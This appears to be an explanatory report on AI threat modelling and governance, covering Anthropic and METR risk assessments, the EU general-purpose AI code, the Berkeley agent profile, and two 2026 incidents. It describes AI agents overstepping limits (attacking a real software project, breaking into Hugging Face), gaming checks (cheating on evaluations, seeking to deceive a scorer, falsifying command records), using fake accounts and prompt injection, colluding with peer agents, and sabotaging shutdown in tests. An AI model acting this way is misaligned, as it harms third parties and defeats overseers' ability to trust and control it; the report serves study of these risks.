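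In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and based its conclusion partly on weeks of deployment without an incident. The incidents since then make such evidence harder to use, so the case for low risk now depends more on capability.

Some arithmetic shows why this is uncomfortable. The chance of a catastrophe by a given route is roughly the chance that the model is capable of it, times the chance that a capable model would try, times the chance that safeguards would fail if it did. Take invented values of 1%, 10% and 10%:

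0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000. If the next model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 1 in 100. If its extra skill also raises its chance of getting past safeguards to 50%, the risk is 1 in 20. A more capable model may also be better at concealing its aims, which would make the 10% for propensity harder to estimate for the models where it matters most.

An argument from limited capability will therefore stop holding as models improve, and Anthropic's has been getting narrower. One of Anthropic's claims in February was that its models had limited capabilities in long software tasks. In August, its main capability claim was about covert capabilities instead.

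The date may be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, developers have less time to replace the capability argument. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will grow without large jumps for a given increase in computing power and research effort, which would let developers find flawed assumptions as they go. They explicitly do not assume that this growth will be slow in calendar time.

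The replacement would have to be good evidence about propensity or safeguards, and methods for producing it are immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wants outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence instead of a general verdict on risk.

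Anthropic's feedback on the October review led to small clarifications and some improvement to METR's method. Anthropic concedes part of METR's case in its list of limitations, since it cannot confidently rule out misalignment while it may be underestimating models' covert capabilities and awareness of testing. It has also announced broader access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to take place on different terms.

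### Replaying an attack

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it is easier to test what a model can do than to test its propensity, meaning whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. One of the institute's own tests provided an unplanned example.

In July 2026, UK AISI was giving models exercises in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

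In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to mislead other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them. If it sincerely believed this, one could call the attack a mistake.

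*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. During a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator generated the response to every action, so nothing reached the internet.

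With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). A prohibition would normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions, where a model might be more likely to follow it, so this rate may overstate how often Mythos 5 would ignore a prohibition in normal use. With only 25 runs, the result is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

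These results are evidence against an innocent mistake. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when someone asked, but did not act on it while pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest the cause was "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its plan is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

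It is less certain whether this counts as "knowingly" causing harm. An answer to a direct question does not show what the model was considering while it worked. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real harm. Shah and colleagues' broad definition would probably still include such cases. It seems right to treat them as misalignment, because giving the model more information did little to stop the attacks.

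Six of the seven models that the researchers compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

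The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains newer models' better behavior. Not all newer models have improved. UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

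The replays are good evidence about why a severe act happened and what would have prevented it, but poor evidence about how often such acts happen. Each replay begins when the model is about to attack, so an attack in every run shows that a model in that position goes through with it, but not how often a model gets into that position in ordinary work.

The findings also matter for safeguards, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a plausible but false reason the model gives for an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. Propensity and opportunity are therefore not independent, and an estimate that multiplies them as if they were will be too low.

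### Cheating rates and rare disasters

Another way to study propensity is to count milder misconduct across many tasks. UK AISI did this in a July study of its own evaluations, in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions from start to finish. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned.

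The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but treated its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Such counts could help a firm choose between models if the models cheat at very different rates on the same tasks.

A low cheating rate is much weaker evidence about rare, severe misconduct. If a severe act has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the act happens once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 30,000 runs. At a large firm whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, it would happen about every ten days.

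More runs help only if the scenarios include whatever triggers the act. There is some reason to treat cheating as a warning sign for worse behaviour, because Mythos 5's attack was itself an attempt to complete a task by forbidden means. But nobody can infer the rate of severe misconduct from the rate of cheating, because a model might often take small shortcuts without ever attacking anyone, or seldom take them and still occasionally do something far worse.

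Records of real use cover more situations, but analysts must decide what to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, a model had been told during a security test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning about evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

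Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about one in five of the institute's runs, though not all of those actions were as serious. None of these figures is the true rate of severe misconduct. The one in 120 million is especially misleading, because the model probably had no chance to misbehave this way in most of the transcripts. A threat model needs the rate among runs that resemble the planned use.

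Alignment researchers disagree about how much rare misconduct contributes to the overall danger. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS also believes that even if every future model were like that, the few inputs where they failed would put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from models that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare failures make the world more likely to end up with such models. If RohanS is right, average behaviour is a weak guide to safety and testers should search harder for unusual triggers. Cotton-Barratt's view makes Anthropic's claim about unknown pervasive misalignment the more important one to check.

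### The example agent

Anthropic's "low" rating should not much reassure the firm that runs the example agent, because the rating is about catastrophe and a far smaller failure could ruin a payment firm. Anthropic also considers customers' use less likely to lead to catastrophe than its own use.

METR's main reason for agreement does not apply to the firm either. An agent trying to cause a catastrophe may need to hide a complicated plan for weeks, but one that disables a fraud check only has to edit a file it already has permission to edit. The firm should therefore assume the agent is capable and concentrate on propensity and opportunity.

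Cheating rates are relevant to propensity because a test that won't pass is an obvious temptation to cheat. As an invented example, suppose the agents complete 500 tasks a month and cheat in 4% of them, or 20 cases. If the engineer reads one change in five, about 16 go unread. Doubling the engineer's sample would still leave about 12 unread, while a model that cheated in only 1% of tasks would leave about four at the original sampling rate. The firm would have to measure its own rates, since ordinary tasks may offer fewer temptations than an evaluation that looks for cheating.

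The replays are most relevant to the notes that the agents keep between sessions, which do the same job as the edited summaries. An agent that wrongly writes "this is only a test environment" may pass that excuse to every later session. A written rule against touching the fraud check would probably help, as the instruction not to attack did, but Mythos 5 sometimes ignored that instruction. Removing the agents' permission to change the check would be safer. The firm could also ask a separate copy of the model directly about each risky change, since several models judged an attack correctly when asked and then carried it out anyway.

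## Governance lists: the EU code of practice and the Berkeley profile for agents

A payment firm could remove its agents' permission to change the fraud check and still have nobody accountable to a customer whose money goes missing. Governance lists address gaps like this. Two of the more detailed lists are the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for companies that develop the most advanced models, and a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, for organisations that build or use agents.

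### Four risks every signatory must assess

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy kept by one of the drafters, includes a statement from the leads of the Safety and Security chapter, who assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

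Signatories must assess four risks for every model in this class.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
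| Harmful manipulation | A model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Loss of control is the alignment threat on the list, and its possible causes include misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The other three entries mostly concern people who use a model to do harm.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. They start with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list candidates under each type, drawing on examples such as threats to privacy, economic security and democratic processes. They then consider where each risk might come from and its characteristics, such as how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

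The possible sources of risk include what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances of its use. One listed tendency is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or the legally protected interests of the people affected. The circumstances include the level of human oversight and the number of users, neither of which is a weakness in the ordinary security sense.

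Finally, the company keeps only the candidate risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which could remove many of them. Discrimination by a mediocre model, for example, may hurt many people, but it doesn't depend on the most advanced capabilities, so it may fall outside the chapter and come under other laws. Concentration of power is on the list of examples, but the company makes the first judgement about whether its model creates that risk, and it is poorly placed to decide whether its own influence is a danger to society.

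### From scenarios to risk tiers

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios and then does "risk modelling", which means working out how the risk could lead to harm. The drafters note that this is often called threat modelling, but they avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They require methods that are at least state of the art but do not name one. An attack tree might supply some of the pathways to harm for cyber offence, while loss of control would also need pathways that start with the model.

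The company must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It may express this in numbers, such as a range of probabilities matched to a range of damage in euros, or with a label such as "moderate". Two signatories could therefore follow the same procedure and produce results that are not comparable.

The company sets risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. They may also incorporate estimates of risk or the model's propensities. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it may choose different acceptance criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

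Suppose a company sets two risk tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws in poorly defended networks, and tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company decides that tier 1 is acceptable as long as it monitors customers' accounts, and that tier 2 would require much stronger safeguards. It counts a model as tier 2 if it succeeds in 20% of a set of difficult tests. Signatories must include a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability and safeguards may fail. The company might therefore act when the model reaches 10%.

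If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with it before going ahead. It may have to add safeguards, restrict or delay a release, or withdraw a model already on the market. It must then repeat the assessment.

Like Anthropic's case for low risk, an argument from capability tiers weakens as models improve. The code partly accounts for this by requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

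A harder problem is that the code sets no maximum level of risk. Companies choose their own risk tiers and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Lenient tiers could satisfy the procedure and still permit a dangerous model. The AI Office can question the justification, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. However, outsiders may see only a summary of the documents.

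### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

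The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

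The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. In September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

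The first hard test concerns agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, but the code commits signatories to managing risk during development as well as after release.

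Staffing is another limit. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. That may be enough to examine a handful of developers closely, but not the thousands of firms that use their models.

Those firms face less pressure for now because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities will enforce much of these rules. The deadline for telling the Commission their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, as 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

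### The Berkeley profile and the four NIST functions

The Berkeley profile starts from the whole agent, including its tools and the other agents it works with. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. The profile extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) had already adapted the framework to general-purpose models.

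NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" supports the other three, which an organisation repeats as the system and its uses change. The right-hand column below draws on the account of the profile in PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising technology.

| Function | What the organisation does | What the profile adds for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Rules on which decisions an agent may take, which tools it may use and whether it may set sub-goals |
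| Map | Works out the system's uses and what could go wrong | Risks that appear when capabilities combine or agents interact |
| Measure | Tests for the risks and tracks them | Comparisons of agent teams with single agents and with people, including tests under partial failure |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat first, and treats them | Minimal access rights, human review of risky actions, and plans for shutdown |

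Many of the profile's risks, such as agents that resist shutdown and planted instructions that spread from agent to agent, also appear on the security and alignment lists. Others are less familiar. For example, people or firms with better agents may gain an advantage over those with worse ones. An agent asked to help draft its own safety rules could also promote a policy with a loophole it can use later.

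Under the Berkeley profile, more autonomous agents get more oversight. Its autonomy levels run from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the agent acts fully autonomously and the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. Within an organisation, automated monitors can track routine actions, staff can review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee can handle the most critical cases.

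Autonomy is an incomplete measure of danger. A fully autonomous agent that sorts holiday photos can do less harm than a closely supervised one that recommends who gets a loan. The profile partly corrects for this by calling for human review of high-risk actions and closer tracking of agents that can take irreversible ones. A firm should therefore rate both an agent's autonomy and its potential for harm, and base oversight on the higher rating.

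### Do the controls assume away the problem?

In March 2026 Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* called the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argued that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The article raised three objections, about checkpoints, shutdown and scope, and recommended a rival catalogue of 48 controls that its own author had compiled.

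The profile recommends human checkpoints that trigger after, for example, a set time without supervision or a set number of calls to outside software. The critic replies that an agent may search, delegate and act within one continuous run, so the important decisions come before the checkpoint. This is a fair objection to triggers based on time or volume, because an agent can delete a database with its first call.

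The criticism is less fair to the profile as a whole. According to PPC Land, the profile also calls for checks on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and for human approval of any communication with outsiders. The critic is also inconsistent here, denying that agents act in separate steps where a checkpoint could fit but recommending human approval before certain actions, which requires such a step. In practice a step usually exists, because the software around the model has to execute each tool call and can hold it for approval.

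The objection about shutdown is stronger. An agent may already have given work to other agents, shared its credentials and started parallel tasks, and stopping it will not stop those agents or tasks. The profile does call for secure delegation and for safeguards against agents that evade shutdown. The critic points out that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, but doesn't explain how its own mechanisms would survive such a model. The critic's alternative adds quarantine, rollback of changes and spending limits. These additions are sensible, but Stanford Law School's article offers no test of them against an agent that tries to get around them.

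The critic also objects that the profile fixes an agent's permissions in advance, although the agent's tasks change as it works. Here the critic confuses what an agent is doing with the most it may do. Under Tallam's rule of shrinking authority, an agent can change its plans while staying within a fixed limit. The difficulty is choosing a limit that is tight enough to be safe but still lets the agent work.

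The profile states that agents may subvert oversight, and it recommends treating them as untrusted when people cannot follow their reasoning, so the criticism that it assumes the problem away is too strong. The critic is right that a firm would still need an engineer to turn many of the profile's recommendations into working controls. The firm would also struggle to show that those controls work because, as the profile notes, methods for measuring deception and emergent behaviour are immature.

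### Threats without an attacker

Governance lists include some threats that security and alignment lists rarely contain, such as missing accountability. If an agent wrongly blocks someone's payment, the model's developer can blame the firm that set up the agent, the firm can blame the model, and the shop can blame both. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum, whom 高 interviewed, argues that developers, the organisations that deploy AI and governments must share responsibility for it. That may be realistic, but without a clear division of duties, each party can leave the work to the others.

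The EU code tries to prevent this within companies that develop models. Signatories assign oversight to their governing bodies and make an executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. Large signatories meet this commitment most directly if that executive doesn't also run research or product development. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

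Competitive pressure is another such threat. According to PPC Land, the profile warns that competition and the pursuit of profit may lead companies to neglect risk management. For example, a hypothetical firm spends €2 million a year on full review of its agent's changes. Without the review, expected annual losses would rise by €1 million for the firm and €3 million for outsiders. Dropping the review would therefore save the firm €1 million a year overall, even though total losses would rise by more than the review costs. If a rival drops its review first and cuts its prices, a firm that keeps reviewing may also lose customers.

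Concentration of power can arise in a similar way, without anyone planning it. Each firm reasonably buys the best available model. If most firms choose the same one, its developer gains influence over prices, what the agents will refuse to do, and which customers get access. The developer could then abuse that position.

A system may also harm people who never used it or agreed to its risks. If an agent blocks someone's payment, that person may not know the agent exists, so they cannot switch it off, choose another product or report the fault to the right company. User complaints and satisfaction scores will miss many such cases.

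None of these threats needs an attacker, because many ordinary decisions combine to cause the harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy (2026)*, a classification for AI audits, describes a technical version of this, in which agents with conflicting objectives may together produce behaviour that none of them intended. Shah and colleagues' structural risks also arise this way.

Often there is no single moment of failure either. The example agent's engineer reads 100 of 500 changes a month. If the agents improve and produce 2,000, the share reviewed falls from one in five to one in twenty, though nobody has decided to weaken the review. At a 4% cheating rate, unread cheating changes rise from 16 a month to 76. An attack tree is awkward for this kind of threat because it needs a definite bad outcome at the top and definite steps below. The firm would do better to track the share of changes that someone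 reviews, set a minimum, and name a person who must slow the agents down when the share falls below it.

When review is weak, a customer who loses money may find nobody to appeal to. This is a further harm, and it belongs in the threat model in its own right. Weak review also makes other threats more likely, and the EU code treats the level of human oversight as a source of risk. A firm should therefore take care not to count the same loss twice.

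### The example agent

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code covers companies that provide models, so the code does not bind the firm that runs the example agent. Most of the firm's possible losses would also be too small to count as systemic. A model can pass its developer's assessment under the code and still be a poor choice for payment software. The firm can ask whether the developer has signed the code and read any published summary of the developer's risk assessment, but the firm still needs its own list of threats.

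| Threat | How it could arise | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Missing accountability | A faulty package charges shoppers twice, and the firm, the model's developer and the shops blame one another | Shoppers |
| Competitive pressure | A rival releases updates daily, so the firm stops waiting for the engineer's review | Customers of both firms |
| Concentration of power | Most payment firms depend on one model, and its developer changes the terms | Payment firms and their customers |
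| Harm to non-users | A stricter fraud check blocks genuine payments from people who have just moved house | People who have never heard of the agents |

The team is near the top of the Berkeley scale because it publishes most of its changes without anyone reading them. It should have detailed logs, narrow permissions and an emergency stop. The Stanford critic's point about shutdown applies here, since stopping the agents will not remove a harmful package that other firms have already installed or cancel a credential they have passed on. The firm needs a way to withdraw packages and revoke credentials, and a named person with the authority to do both at night. It also needs a complaints route that a shopper can find without knowing that an agent was involved.

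## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, read with each list

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No outsider had hijacked the agents. OpenAI had asked them to attack software inside the test, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Each of the three kinds of list should have had a category for such an event.

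### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

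OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, but they all installed software from the same internal store and found that they could leave messages for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent organised the work of hundreds of others. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing.

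On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR attribute different motives to the agents. According to OpenAI, the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. The scorer made no such check,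 and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

METR's explanation is more convincing for the main attack, because agents that could already produce the flags would have had little use for stolen answers. OpenAI's may fit some of the earlier activity, when agents asked on the board for public material about their tasks. The difference matters for a threat model because keeping answers out of agents' reach only prevents answer theft. If agents look for information about how their work will be judged, anything that describes the checks becomes a target. For the example agent, that would include any file explaining how the engineer chooses which changes to read.

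The accounts also conflict on whether agents falsified their own records. In 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, METR found clear evidence that an agent had made the record show one command while running another. The cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs.

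METR's evidence has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR found that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms in the comments and called for the access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

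### The damage

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's worker systems and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the intruder tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers rely on. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

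According to OpenAI, its models also broke into four accounts that other organisations held on four public services (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. The harm was therefore much smaller than the agents' access would have allowed, and a threat model should record both the harm and the access.

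| Reading | Closest entry on a list | Asset | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: an unauthorised intrusion | Rogue agents (OWASP) | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and private data | Separate credentials and several independent barriers |
| Alignment: an uninstructed search for information about scoring | Misalignment (Shah and colleagues) | Human oversight, including test results that people can trust | Training that does not reward cheating, and monitoring of agents' reasoning |
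| Governance: harm to a third party | Loss of control (EU code) | Outsiders' systems and the public's safety | A clear duty to stop unsafe tests, with liability for the harm |

### An intruder that starts inside

For Hugging Face, this was a familiar kind of intrusion carried out unusually fast. The company closed the flaws and removed the intruder before it knew who was responsible, and knowing the agents' motive would have changed little of that work. It did learn something new when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a model on its own machines instead, and recommends having one ready before an incident.

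On OpenAI's side, OWASP's entry on rogue agents comes closest to describing what happened. Its entry on identity and privilege abuse covers another weakness, a credential that OpenAI had given many agents to share. Neither entry would have led an engineer to expect hundreds of separate agents to organise themselves. The agents sent genuine messages over a channel that should not have existed, whereas the entry on communication between agents brings to mind a forged message.

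Events before the break-in show what can go wrong when responders treat an incident like this purely as a security problem. In late June, agents taking the same test gained administrator access to the software store. OpenAI's responders found the compromise on 5 July, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to the store's developer. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and were reaching the internet by another route. The responders had fixed a real flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways round them.

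*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda by researchers at the AI security firm Irregular, the research institute RAND and other organisations, compares such agents to both insiders and outsiders. The break-in fits that comparison well, since the agents started behind OpenAI's defences with a valid credential, as a dishonest employee would. They also found unknown flaws and kept going after thousands of failed attempts, like skilled outside attackers. Firms usually manage employees through background checks and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which have no close equivalent for a model. They usually keep outsiders away with barriers at the network's edge, but these agents were already past some of them.

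The agenda's experts ranked threat modelling of AI that attacks its own host infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, a score that compares a project's importance with the effort it needs and with how much work others are already doing. It was not in their top ten for importance, where a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI came first. The experts therefore seem to have seen this kind of threat modelling as a good use of effort, but not as one of the field's most important problems.

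These rankings deserve only moderate weight. Fourteen people took part in the workshop that scored the projects, and seven more judged how difficult each project would be, so a few different opinions could have moved a project several places. The agenda describes the field as of early 2026, and the experts probably gave their scores before the break-in. Several of its authors work for companies that sell related services, though RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of commercial influence.

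### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment requires that agents act knowingly, and METR has fairly strong evidence that these agents did. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. At least one declined after concluding that the plan was malicious.

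An alignment researcher could have predicted this type of behaviour, since UK AISI had already found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, but the scale was harder to foresee. One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface offered no way to do so. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. During the test, agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the agents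 to persist, which gave them more chances to go wrong.

Given this account, OpenAI can remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding solutions that break the rules, and monitor agents' reasoning for signs of either problem. It also reports that the models can be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. If that result holds up, the behaviour looks like context-dependent misalignment, the kind for which Anthropic's risk report relies partly on safeguards.

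A hundredfold fall in propensity might not reduce the harm a hundredfold, however. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and hundreds of others could then use them. When agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them misbehaves matters more than the average rate. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1% chance of starting an attack. Among 700 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is

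1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

At a rate a hundred times lower, 0.01%, the chance is still about 7%. These rates are invented, and real agents influence one another, but a firm that runs many agents should do this calculation before it is reassured by a low rate per agent.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of the cause. The agreement with METR did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has asked for both questions to be covered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

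### Who answers for the harm

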